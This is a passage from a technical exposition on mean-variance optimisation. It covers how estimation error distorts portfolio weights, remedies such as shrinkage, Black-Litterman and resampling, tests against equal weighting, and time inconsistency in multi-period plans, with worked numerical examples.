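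In the earlier example, the share fund and bond fund have expected returns of 10% and 6%, standard deviations of 20% and 10%, and no correlation. The difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 22.4%, so even with 125 years of data, the estimate of the 4-point gap in expected returns has a typical error of 2 points. By contrast, one year of daily returns is enough to estimate the share fund's standard deviation to within about 0.9 points.

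A long record doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the true means can change. Broadie describes the choice of record length as a trade-off between too few observations and observations too old to be relevant. The table shows the typical error in the portfolio's mean in his simulations, in percentage points per month. He used the same form of the mean-variance objective as here, with monthly returns written as fractions.

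| λ | 24 months | 120 months | 600 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (in effect, minimum variance) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The means on the true frontier run only from 1.26% to 2.20%, so an error of 0.37 is large. The errors shrink as λ rises, because a very cautious investor barely uses the estimated means. Many later researchers therefore study the minimum-variance portfolio, the mixture with the lowest variance, which can be found without estimating means.

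### Many assets and few observations

An individual covariance is easier to estimate than an individual mean, but there are far more covariances. With 100 assets, there are 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, and with 500 assets, the number of variances and covariances rises to 125,250.

If the assets outnumber the observations, the sample covariance matrix is singular, so it has no inverse. Suppose one asset returned 1% and then 3% in two successive months, while another returned 2% and then 8%. An investor who had put 150% into the first and −50% into the second would have earned exactly 0.5% in both months, so this portfolio has no risk in the data. Such a portfolio always exists when there are more assets than observations, and an optimiser would treat it as safe. Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues V*, note that the 500 shares of the S&P 500 index need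 at least 501 independent observations, but that commercial risk models typically use 60 months of data.

Estimation error causes problems well before the estimated covariance matrix becomes singular. With normally distributed returns, T observations and N assets, the estimated variance of the minimum-variance portfolio is about (1 − N/T) times the true minimum, while its actual variance is about 1/(1 − N/T) times the true minimum. For 50 assets and 60 months of returns, these factors are one sixth and six. If the lowest attainable standard deviation is 10%, the portfolio's estimated standard deviation will be about 4% and its actual standard deviation about 24%.

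Statisticians describe this through eigenvalues, which here are the variances of a set of uncorrelated portfolios. In a small sample, the largest eigenvalues come out too large and the smallest too small. Inverting the covariance matrix means dividing by them, so the portfolios whose risk the analyst most underestimates get the most money. Consistent with this, *Mens* (2026) finds that the extreme eigenvalues distort minimum-variance weights the most.

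Some errors in the covariance matrix do no harm. For instance, doubling every entry leaves the minimum-variance portfolio unchanged. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) tries to identify exactly which errors matter, whereas earlier work mostly measured the total damage.

### The dispute over which errors matter most

In 1993 Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba compared the three kinds of error in a study reprinted as *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice* (2013). They changed the inputs by random percentages, recomputed the best portfolio and measured the loss in cash equivalent, the certain return the investor would accept in place of the portfolio. For an investor with moderate risk tolerance, errors in the means were about eleven times as damaging as errors of the same relative size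 in the variances, and more than twenty times as damaging as those in the covariances.

Michaud and Michaud call this ranking a fallacy. They object that Chopra and Ziemba perturbed the inputs instead of simulating histories, and so did not measure how an investor with estimated inputs would perform. They cite a 1996 simulation by Philippe Jorion in which errors in the covariance matrix were often worse than errors in the means. They also argue that the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of assets, so with thousands of shares, errors in the risk estimates will often outweigh errors in the means.

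The Michauds also have a commercial interest. They patented a rival method, resampling, and their firm, New Frontier Advisors, holds the exclusive licence. Resampling corrects for errors in estimates of risk as well as return, so it would be less valuable if errors in risk hardly mattered.

Still, their argument about numbers is right when there are nearly as many assets as observations, as the example with 50 assets and 60 months shows. With ten asset classes and twenty years of monthly data, however, the factor 1/(1 − N/T) is only 1.04, and errors in the means are clearly the bigger problem. DeMiguel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the means in their own mathematical analysis.

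### Shrinking the means

One remedy is to pull all the estimated means towards a common value, on the grounds that the highest are probably too high and the lowest too low. Jorion's version, from 1986, uses the estimated mean of the minimum-variance portfolio, m, as the common value. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* (2017) gives the formulas. The analyst replaces each estimated mean with

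(1 − δ) × estimated mean + δ × m,

where

δ = (N + 2) / (N + 2 + Td).

Here d measures how far the estimated means lie from m, relative to the assets' risk. It equals xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where x is the vector of deviations from m. If d is large or the record is long, δ is small and the analyst mostly keeps the original estimates.

For the two assets with estimated means of 9.0% and 8.5%, m is 8.75%. With ten years of data, standard deviations of 20% and a correlation of 0.9, δ is 0.99. Shrinking removes nearly all of the gap between the means, and the weights change from 77% and 23% to almost exactly 50% each. This is sensible because ten years of returns provide little information about a gap of half a point. Even with a hundred years of data, the weights would be only about 52% and 48%.

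### Shrinking the covariances

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf applied the same idea to the covariance matrix in the early 2000s. Their linear method averages the sample matrix S with a simple target matrix F:

(1 − α)S + αF.

The target F might give all pairs of assets the same correlation, or no correlation. The sample estimate S is accurate on average but noisy, and mixing in F reduces the noise but adds bias. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for estimating from the data the α that minimizes expected squared error. If the target has no correlations and α is 0.3, an estimated correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.63. In the two-asset example, raising the first mean from 8.0% to 9.0% then moves the first weight from 43% to 56%, instead of from 21% to 77%. So shrinking covariances also limits how much errors in the means change the weights.

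Linear shrinkage with a target proportional to the identity matrix moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf's later nonlinear methods correct each eigenvalue separately. As *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) describes it, the analyst splits the sample matrix into its eigenvalues and the corresponding portfolios, estimates how densely the eigenvalues cluster, uses this density to correct each one, and reassembles the matrix with the original portfolios. According to *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026), the correction pulls neighbouring eigenvalues together.

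The choice between linear and nonlinear shrinkage can depend on how many assets there are relative to observations. *Mens* converts returns into ranks, which makes the estimate less sensitive to extreme months, and combines this with nonlinear shrinkage. When there were fewer assets than observations, the method gave less volatile portfolios that were cheaper to trade. Linear shrinkage was safer once the number of assets reached the number of observations.

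There is good evidence that shrinkage reduces risk. In *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025), every shrinkage method produced a lower variance on new data than both equal weights and the plain sample matrix, and the advantage grew with the number of assets. *Zero Variance Portfolio* (2026) shows mathematically that when assets vastly outnumber observations, a portfolio built from the data can have a much lower variance than equal weights if a few common factors drive the returns. Both results concern only variance, so they don't show that an investor gets a better balance of mean and variance.

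### Limiting the weights

A cruder remedy is to ban short selling (negative weights) or cap the size of each holding. For the two assets with a correlation of 0.99, the ban changes the weights from 635% and −535% to 100% and 0%. The mixture is still wrong, but its standard deviation is 20% instead of 26%.

Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma explained in 2003 why even wrong limits can help. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) summarises their proof. Banning short selling gives the same minimum-variance portfolio as lowering the covariances of the assets that the ban holds at zero, then optimising without the ban. An optimiser typically sells an asset short when its estimated covariance with the others is high, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high. The ban is therefore a form of shrinkage that needs no formula for α.

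Another option is to leave assets out. In *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025), Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins choose how many assets to include by weighing the benefits of diversification against the extra estimation error. Portfolio rules restricted in this way did substantially better than the same rules applied to all available assets.

### Black-Litterman

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman proposed deriving expected returns from the market's current weights instead of from past averages. Their method solves the portfolio formula for the returns instead of the weights. If the market's weights w are optimal, the expected returns must be 2λΣw. The investor then adds personal views, such as "the first asset will beat the second by one point", and states how uncertain each one is. The method averages the implied returns and the views, weighting each by its precision, and passes the result to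 an optimiser.

Suppose the market holds two assets in equal amounts, both have a standard deviation of 20%, their correlation is 0.9, and λ is 1. The implied expected returns are 7.6% each. An investor who fully believes the view above, and keeps the average at 7.6%, would hold 112% of the first asset and −12% of the second. If the investor trusts the view only as much as the market's implied returns, the method halves the gap, and the holdings become 81% and 19%. An investor with no views holds the market.

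*Deconstructing Black Litterman*, a critical paper from New Frontier Advisors, points out that Black and Litterman offer a single portfolio, whereas Markowitz offered a frontier. Non-financial uses face a more basic obstacle, because a warehouse manager, for example, has no market of competing stocking policies whose prices show what everyone else expects.

### Resampling

In resampling, the analyst uses the estimated inputs to simulate many artificial histories, each as long as the original record. The analyst then re-estimates the means and covariances from each history and computes a new efficient frontier. The final portfolio is the average of the corresponding portfolios on all these frontiers. If half the histories produced weights of 21% and 79% and the other half 77% and 23%, the average would be 49% and 51%.

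*Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2008) presents resampling as a solution to oversensitive portfolios. Its strongest evidence is a 2003 simulation by Markowitz and Nilufer Usmen, in which resampling with plain inputs beat ordinary optimisation with inputs improved by Bayesian statistics. But in *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, the Michauds' own firm reports that resampling lost to ordinary optimisation in about 30% of cases. The firm attributes these failures to unusual combinations of risk and return, which it admits may be common in real markets.

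### Robust optimisation

A robust optimiser picks the portfolio with the best score under the worst plausible inputs. Suppose the investor accepts as plausible all lists of means within a certain statistical distance of the estimates μ̂. The objective then becomes

w'μ̂ − κ√(w'Σw/T) − λw'Σw,

where κ says how far the plausible means extend. The new middle term is a penalty for uncertainty about the portfolio's mean, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. (Designers of learning agents use similar penalties when an agent has had to learn its reward from data.)

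This version makes the investor hold more cash but does not correct the mix of risky assets. The new penalty depends only on w'Σw and T, so the risky assets are still held in proportion to Σ⁻¹μ̂. To change the mix, the investor has to use a different set of plausible means, such as a separate range for each asset, or rule out cash.

Errors in the covariances and in the shape of the distribution are harder to guard against. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) shows that skewness and fat tails affect how much an estimated portfolio varies from sample to sample, even though the objective contains only the mean and variance.

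### How much to trust the estimates

In 2007 Raymond Kan and Guofu Zhou calculated how much estimation error costs on average. The simplest case assumes that the investor knows Σ, estimates only the means, and can hold cash that earns nothing. The investor uses w = (1/2λ)Σ⁻¹μ̂, and the average true score is then

(θ² − N/T) / 4λ.

Here θ is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio, meaning its expected return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation. (This is Roy's ratio with the riskless rate as the disaster level.) N/T is the loss from estimation error. If it exceeds θ², the investor would be better off holding only cash. With 25 assets and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the investor needs 100 years of data to do as well as holding only cash.

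The investor can reduce the loss by investing only a fraction of the amount that the formula recommends. The best fraction is

θ² / (θ² + N/T),

which comes to 9% for 25 assets and ten years of data. In reality the investor has to estimate θ as well. Kan and Zhou also showed how to split the money between cash, the estimated best portfolio and the estimated minimum-variance portfolio. Adding the last of these helps because it doesn't depend on the means.

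Jun Tu and Zhou later combined estimated portfolios with the equally weighted portfolio and found that the combination could outperform either one alone. *On the Combination of Naive and Mean-Variance Portfolio Strategies* (2024) shows that the shares given to the two portfolios shouldn't have to add up to one, because that requirement restricts how much cash the investor can hold. Dropping it makes the shares harder to estimate, so the paper shrinks them too.

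### The comparison with equal weights

All these remedies are more complicated than dividing the money equally. According to the Babylonian Talmud, Rabbi Issac bar Aha recommended in the fourth century keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. *Optimal versus naive diversification*, published by DeMiguel and colleagues in 2009, tested whether modern methods do better than an equal split.

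DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested fourteen portfolio models against equal weights on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included Jorion's shrinkage, Kan and Zhou's combination, a robust portfolio and several versions with limits on the weights. Each month they estimated the inputs from the preceding years, formed the portfolios and recorded the next month's return. No model was consistently better than equal weights on Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover (how much the investor has to trade).

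The minimum-variance portfolio with limits on the weights had the best Sharpe ratios, but its advantage was not statistically significant in any dataset. Models that corrected for estimation error without limiting the weights did much worse.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how many months of data ordinary mean-variance optimisation needs to beat equal weights. Using figures typical of US shares, they found that it needs about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, while analysts normally use 60 or 120.

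The formula from the previous section shows why the numbers are so high. Equal weights involve no estimation error, so optimisation does better only if the difference between the two squared Sharpe ratios is larger than N/T. If the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and equal weights have 0.12 (figures chosen for illustration), the difference is 0.0081. With 25 assets, optimisation then needs more than 25/0.0081, or about 3,086, months of data. It needs far less when equal weights are a poor choice.

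Equal weights were probably a good choice in these datasets, because most of the "assets" were already diversified portfolios, such as whole industries. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* shows that if the market portfolio is the best one available, equal weights perform almost as well. For 25 assets with individual risk of 20% and market risk of 16%, they achieve about 97% of the market's Sharpe ratio. The paper also finds that optimisation can do better when some assets are sufficiently mispriced, and that several mean-variance strategies beat equal weights in data up to 2015.

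### Replies and later tests

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the inputs, arguing that a rolling five-year average is a bad and often implausible forecast of expected returns. They built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets, using either no expected returns or simple, stable assumptions based on longer records. Their optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the argument on the website of State Street, a financial firm where Kritzman and Turkington hold senior positions.

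This reply defends optimisation by giving up on recent average returns, which concedes much of DeMiguel and colleagues' argument. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly found that mean-variance investors do well if they have a modest ability to forecast, but it is hard for them to know in advance whether they have it.

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in 2012 that the 2009 comparison had focused on strategies with extreme positions and heavy trading. They proposed weighting each asset by the inverse of its estimated variance and ignoring correlations. This method avoids inverting a matrix, keeps all the weights positive and requires little trading. In their tests, it beat equal weights even after trading costs.

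Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments*, suspected that the reported successes of mean-variance rules depended on the choice of data. Li collected thirteen rules whose inventors had reported that they beat equal weights. All thirteen did so on a popular dataset of 25 portfolios sorted by company size and book value. Li then formed 6,000 datasets from randomly chosen US shares. No rule beat equal weights significantly in more than 10% of these datasets, and most did significantly worse on average.

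Li proposed switching between optimisation and equal weights, depending on the estimated means, volatilities and correlations. This method beat equal weights in the same 6,000 datasets, but it deserves the same suspicion until someone tests it on other data.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for six datasets. The middle column gives the ratios that optimisation would have achieved with hindsight, and the last column gives those it achieved with inputs estimated from the preceding 120 months.

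| Dataset | Equal weights | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.140 |
| US industries | 0.221 | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| Countries | 0.092 | 0.273 | 0.044 |
| Market and two factors | 0.152 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Size and value portfolios, market | 0.189 | 0.479 | 0.263 |
| The same with three more factors | 0.194 | 0.695 | 0.422 |

Optimisation with estimated inputs did worse than equal weights in four datasets and better in two, but only one of those two wins was statistically significant. No strategy beat equal weights in every dataset. More strategies beat equal weights in at least some datasets than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to higher volatility in recent years. Neither longer records nor longer holding periods made any strategy beat equal weights consistently.

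### Estimation outside finance

Estimation error remains a problem when planning over several periods. *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) treats it as a central difficulty, especially when there are many assets relative to the amount of data. However, most non-financial uses differ from investing in ways that change which errors matter.

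A robot follows one policy at a time, so its designer has no covariance matrix to invert and can't end up with weights of 635% and −535%, but the selection effect remains. If a designer tests 1,000 equally good policies and each estimated score has an independent, normally distributed error of 1 point, the winner will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Testing the winner on fresh runs gives an unbiased estimate. A designer with a simulator can do this easily, but an investor can't generate a new sample of historical returns.

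The ranking of errors can also reverse, so that the error in the variance term is larger than the error in the mean. If total reward is normally distributed, n runs estimate its mean with a typical error of σ/√n. The error in the variance, multiplied by λ, is λσ²√(2/n). The ratio of the second error to the first is therefore √2λσ. For a share fund with a standard deviation of 20% and λ = 2, the ratio is 0.57 with annual data and far smaller with daily data. For a robot with a standard deviation of 10 points and λ = 0.1, it is 1.4. The robot's designer gets only one total reward per run, so they can't reduce the ratio by measuring more often.

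Rare events make the variance even harder to estimate. At λ = 0.1, the earlier option that pays 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01 has a true score of −7.9. In 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that the large prize never appears, which makes the estimated variance zero and the estimated score 1. If the prize appears twice, the estimated score is −16.6.

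## Why can a mean-variance plan stop being optimal halfway through?

A decision-maker can find the plan with the best mean-variance score, follow half of it, and then discover that the other half is no longer the best way to continue. This can happen even if they know every probability, λ stays the same, and the plan allowed for every surprise. Economists call this time inconsistency.

### The law of total variance

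Suppose the decision-maker stops partway through a run to review the plan. By then they know some history, meaning the states, actions and rewards so far. The law of total variance splits the variance of the total reward G at that point:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | history)] + Var(E[G | history]).

E stands for the average, Var for the variance, and the vertical bar for "given". E[Var(G | history)] is the remaining variance, which measures how uncertain the total still is at the review, averaged over all possible histories. Var(E[G | history]) is the variance between histories, which measures how much the expected total differs across histories.

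At the review, only one history has happened. The expected total given that history is a single number, so the variance between histories has dropped out, and the decision-maker counts only the remaining variance. At the start they counted both. So

score at the start = average score at the review − λ Var(E[G | history]).

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever the plan has led. The principle holds for the mean, because the average of the expected totals at the review is the expected total at the start. Choosing the best continuation after each history therefore gives the best plan overall. The variance between histories breaks this. It makes the right action after good luck depend on what the plan does after bad luck, which no longer concerns a decision-maker who has had good luck. (A penalty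 on the variance of each step's reward, given the situation at that step, would not cause this conflict.)

### The coin example

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a small process to show what a mean-variance plan has to do. An agent tosses a coin that pays 0 or 1 with equal odds, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. With λ = 3, an agent that always chooses the 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the plan scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that chooses the 1 after a toss that pays 0, and the 0 after a toss that pays 1, always ends with exactly 1. This plan has no variance, so it scores 1, the best possible score.

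Suppose the coin has paid 1. Refusing gives a certain total of 1 and accepting a certain total of 2. Neither has any variance, so the agent now scores refusing at 1 and accepting at 2, and accepts. All the variance of always accepting came from the coin, so none remains once it has landed. This choice conflicts with the original plan only if λ is above 2. Below that, always accepting is also the best plan from the start.

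### Is refusing a mistake?

Mannor and Tsitsiklis call it counterintuitive that someone who has received unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later to keep the variance small. Borch's objection applies here over two steps, since always accepting gives 1 or 2 and the refusing plan gives 1, so always accepting stochastically dominates it. If the rewards are money, refusing is hard to defend. The monotone mean-variance score, which lets the decision-maker discard part of a windfall on paper, is also higher for accepting. With a third of the lucky agent's extra unit counted, always accepting scores 1.083.

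But sometimes variance does actual harm. In the coating process from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, for example, the components should be alike. If the first pass leaves an unusually thick layer on one component, skipping the second pass keeps it similar to the rest. This reason for skipping is as good after the first pass as before it, because the other components actually exist, unlike the other fortunes an investor might have had.

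As a rough rule, if someone will compare the runs or has relied on a forecast made at the start, the added predictability justifies what is lost by refusing to change the plan at the review. In that case, the mistake is to ignore the variance between histories at that point. Otherwise, the refusal is better seen as a defect of the objective.

### Precommitment

A decision-maker who judges plans from the starting point can choose the best one then and follow it whatever happens. The economist Robert Strotz called this precommitment in the 1950s, when he studied people who revised their plans because of how they discounted the future. Precommitment is probably easier for a machine than for a person, because a designer can fix the machine's policy in advance. The problem returns if the machine recalculates its plan along the way.

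Finding the precommitment policy takes a trick, since working backwards from the last decision fails. Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, solved the problem for portfolios by embedding it in a family of easier ones. The best plan also minimises the average squared distance between the total and a target, the satiation point of quadratic utility:

b = mean + 1/(2λ).

For any fixed b, minimizing the expected squared distance is an ordinary expected-value problem, so dynamic programming works as long as the agent keeps track of its total so far. Since the right b depends on the mean of the best plan, the method solves this easier problem for all values of b and picks the b whose plan has the best mean-variance score. Xun Yu Zhou and Duan Li extended the method to continuous time in the same year.

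In the coin example, the refusing plan has a mean of 1, so its target at λ = 3 is 1.167. An agent with this target and a total of 1 refuses the extra unit, because 1 is closer to 1.167 than 2 is, so the plan is consistent with its target. The plan of always accepting is also consistent with its target of 1.667, which is closer to 2 than to 1. Since both plans pass this test, choosing between them requires comparing their scores, which are 1 for refusing and 0.75 for accepting.

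For portfolios there is a formula, of which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, give a general version. In the simplest case, the investor divides the money between one share fund and cash that earns nothing, and may borrow without limit. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the fund's return in each period, and let h = m²/s². With n periods and starting wealth x₀, the target is

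b = x₀ + (1 + h)ⁿ/(2λ),

and an investor whose current wealth is x puts (b − x)m/(m² + s²) into the fund.

The share fund from the earlier examples has a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. With λ = 2, starting wealth of 1 and a five-year horizon, the target is 1.76, and the investor begins by borrowing to hold 1.53 in the fund. If the fund gains 30% in the first year, wealth rises to 1.46 and the investor cuts the holding to 0.61. If the fund loses 10%, wealth falls to 0.85 and the investor raises the holding to 1.83. Cutting risk after gains and adding it after losses is a milder version of refusing the second unit.

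*Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) points out that the investor would choose the precommitted plan again at each review if the trade-off between mean and variance shifted with wealth in a particular way. In the example, λ would have to rise from 2 to 4 after the good year and fall to 1.33 after the bad one. Few people would describe their attitude to risk that way, especially the willingness to take more risk after a loss.

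### Equilibrium policies

Strotz's other proposal was consistent planning, in which the decision-maker chooses the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Later economists recast this as a game. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) describes a different player at each point in time, each of whom can be thought of as a version of the decision-maker. An equilibrium policy is one that no player wants to depart from, given what the later players will do.

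Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri applied the idea to mean-variance portfolios in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation* (2010). They found a recursive version of the objective that makes dynamic programming work again. At each step, the investor takes the later choices as given and maximises the average score at the next step minus λ times the variance between histories. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci built a general theory on the same approach. Their 2016 paper with Mariana Khapko, *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, starts from the observation that a plan that is optimal from one starting point may not be optimal from a later one, which makes the concept of optimality itself problematic.

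In the coin example, the agent knows that it will accept the second unit however the coin lands, so the equilibrium policy is always to accept, with a score of 0.75. The original version in Mannor and Tsitsiklis also lets the agent stop before the toss with a total of 0. Tossing and then always accepting scores 1.5 − λ/4, which is negative when λ is above 6. At λ = 8, the equilibrium agent therefore stops and gets 0, although the toss would have given it at least 1. The equilibrium policy is bad here because it avoids variance among outcomes that are all better than stopping.

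The equilibrium investor in the five-year example applies Markowitz's one-period formula every year, putting m/(2λs²), or 0.625, into the fund. The amount stays the same whether the investor's wealth has doubled or halved, which makes little sense for most people. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou later avoided this by letting λ depend on current wealth.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz object that an equilibrium policy is not optimal for the problem the decision-maker started with. Their example is a control problem that contains the square of an average instead of a variance. The controller tries to minimize the expected sum of the squared pushes plus the square of the average final position. Random shocks that average zero move the position, which starts at 0. Never pushing gives a total of 0, because the average final position is already 0. But once a shock has moved the position, the controller expects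 to finish away from 0, so the equilibrium policy pushes back. With two steps, pushes that move the position by their own size, and shocks with a standard deviation of 10, the equilibrium policy gives a total of 25. This total grows without limit as the shocks get larger.

### Continual re-optimisation

The decision-maker can also recalculate the best plan at every step and carry out only its first action. Jesper Pedersen and Goran Peskir proposed this for mean-variance portfolios in 2017. Like the equilibrium decision-maker, the re-optimising one ignores the past, but also ignores the fact that the plan will change again.

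In the coin example with the option to stop, the agent first adopts the refusing plan, which scores 1, so it tosses the coin. After a lucky toss, it recalculates and accepts the second unit. The table shows all three policies, scored from the start.

| Policy | Total at λ = 3 | Score | Total at λ = 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
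| Re-optimised | 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 1 or 2 | −0.5 |

At λ = 8, the re-optimising agent has the worst score, even though it never ends with less than the other two agents and ends with more half the time. However, this example favours re-optimisation because the agent gives up nothing to gain the second unit.

Investing is a fairer test, because the fund can lose money. Over the five years, the results are:

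| Policy | Held in fund, first year | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | 1.53 | 1.51 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Equilibrium | 0.625 | 1.31 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| Re-optimised | 1.53 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 1.05 |

The re-optimising investor starts with the same large holding as the committed one, but never makes the cuts after gains that were supposed to justify it. Whatever their wealth, they follow a fixed schedule, holding 1.53 in the fund in the first year and 0.625 in the last. The mean is the same as with precommitment, but the standard deviation is a third larger. With a six-year horizon, the re-optimising investor scores 0.95, less than the 1 they would get by holding only cash.

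The advantage of precommitment over the equilibrium policy grows with the horizon. Over n periods, precommitment adds ((1 + h)ⁿ − 1)/(4λ) to the score, which grows exponentially with n, while the equilibrium policy adds nh/(4λ), which grows linearly. The two are equal when there is only one period.

Pedersen and Peskir reply that a mean-variance score calculated at the starting point is meaningless to someone who refuses to judge plans from there. They prefer to compare expected final wealth, by which re-optimisation does as well as precommitment and better than the equilibrium policy. This is consistent, but the comparison leaves out risk, which was the reason for using a mean-variance objective.

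Their results for an investor with a variance ceiling instead of a fixed λ are a stronger warning. If this investor trades continuously and applies the same ceiling afresh at every moment, the expected gain over cash is twice that of a committed investor with the same ceiling, but the variance measured from the start has no limit. A fund manager who checks a risk limit every day can therefore comply with it every time and still take far more risk over the year than the limit seems to allow. The choice between a ceiling and a λ, which is only a matter of convenience in a single-period problem, matters a great deal under continual re-optimisation.

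### Taking money out

A precommitted plan can have a more serious problem than disagreeing with a later λ. Suppose the fund in the five-year example gains 70% in the first year. Wealth is now 2.07, well above the target of 1.76. The amount to invest under the formula, (b − x)m/(m² + s²), is now −0.61, so the investor sells short a fund that rises on average. This position loses money on average, and the plan calls for it because squared distance penalizes wealth above the target as much as wealth the same distance below it. Following the plan gives a mean final wealth of 1.89 with a standard deviation of 0.15, while holding cash would give 2.07 for certain.

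*Better than dynamic mean-variance* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2012) shows that an investor can improve on such a plan by withdrawing money. In its example, the investor takes out 0.36, keeps 1.71 invested and raises the target to 2.01. Final wealth still has a mean of 1.89 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the investor has 0.36 to spend. *Better Than Optimal Mean–variance Portfolio Policy in Multi-Period Asset–liability Management Problem* (Cui, Li and Yang) derives a similar improvement for investors who also have debts to cover.

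The improvement depends on leaving the withdrawn money out of the score. If the investor counts it as part of final wealth, both the mean and the variance rise, and the combined result can't beat the precommitted plan, which was already the best plan without withdrawals. So the finding is better read as evidence that the score undervalues large gains than as a way to raise the score.

Cui and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard than time consistency, called time consistency in efficiency. At every stage, the rest of the plan must lie on the efficient frontier for the remaining time, but it may lie at a different point from the one the original λ would pick. According to *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014), a committed investor without trading restrictions can fail even this standard, because once wealth passes a threshold, the investor ends up minimising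 both the mean and the variance. *Dynamic Factor Model-Based Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Portfolio Constraints* (2025) works out when a plan with limits on the holdings meets the standard.

Cui, Li and Shi show in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market* that wealth never crosses the threshold if prices move without jumps and the investor trades continuously. The investor's holding shrinks to zero as wealth approaches the threshold, so the committed investor always stays on the frontier. The monotone score corrects only for outcomes above the satiation point, so it makes no difference in such a market and can't cure time inconsistency in general. The investor in the example can cross the threshold only because they trade once a year, and they cross it only if the fund gains more than 50% in a year.

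### Making the probability distribution the state

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz argue that the inconsistency depends on what information the state contains. They replace the original state, such as the investor's current wealth, with the probability distribution of that state as seen from the start. An action then becomes a rule that assigns a decision to every possible level of wealth.

In the coin example, the state after the toss is then "a total of 0 or 1, with equal odds", whichever way the coin landed, so the agent has to choose one rule for both cases. The rule "accept after 0, refuse after 1" still scores 1 and "always accept" still scores 0.75, because the calculation still includes the variance between histories. The agent therefore has no reason to change the plan.

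An agent that knows the present distribution and the rule can also calculate the next distribution with certainty. This makes the problem deterministic, so Bellman's principle holds again and working backwards from the last step gives the best plan. Cui, Li and Li (2013), in *Unified Framework of Mean-Field Formulations for Optimal Multi-period Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, had taken a step in this direction by planning for expected wealth alongside actual wealth.

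When the starting wealth is certain, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's method gives the same policy and score as precommitment. It is therefore a better way to derive that policy, and it also applies to other objectives that contain a nonlinear function of an average. But the lucky agent still has no new reason to refuse the second unit, and has to act as if it had not seen the coin land.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also suggest that this is natural if the distribution describes a large population of agents instead of one agent's chances. A planner for the whole population has no lucky toss to react to, because on any toss, half of the agents are lucky. This reading fits the coated components well, since the engineer deals with all the thicknesses at once, but a lone investor would have to imagine the population.

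Using the distribution as the state makes the state much larger. With ten possible totals, the ordinary state is one of ten values, but the distribution is a list of ten probabilities that can vary continuously. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* calls the resulting computation intractable and instead searches over the target b, as Li and Ng did. In special cases the state is smaller. If the shocks and the starting state are normally distributed and the agent uses only linear rules, every later state is also normally distributed, so the agent only has to track its mean and variance.

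## Which variance should a sequence of decisions keep low?

So far the penalty has applied to total-reward variance, which measures how much the total reward varies from one run to another. But a decision-maker may dislike other kinds of variation among the individual rewards. Per-step variance measures how much single rewards vary around one common average, across both time steps and runs. A more recent criterion compares each reward only with the average reward at the same time step.

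The table shows all three for processes with two steps, no discounting and an average reward of 5 per step. The last column averages the variances of the two steps.

| Rewards | Total-reward variance | Per-step variance | Variance around each step's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, then 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, then 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 then 10, or 10 then 0, with equal odds | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 or 10 at each step, independently | 50 | 25 | 25 |
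| 0 both times or 10 both times, with equal odds | 100 | 25 | 25 |

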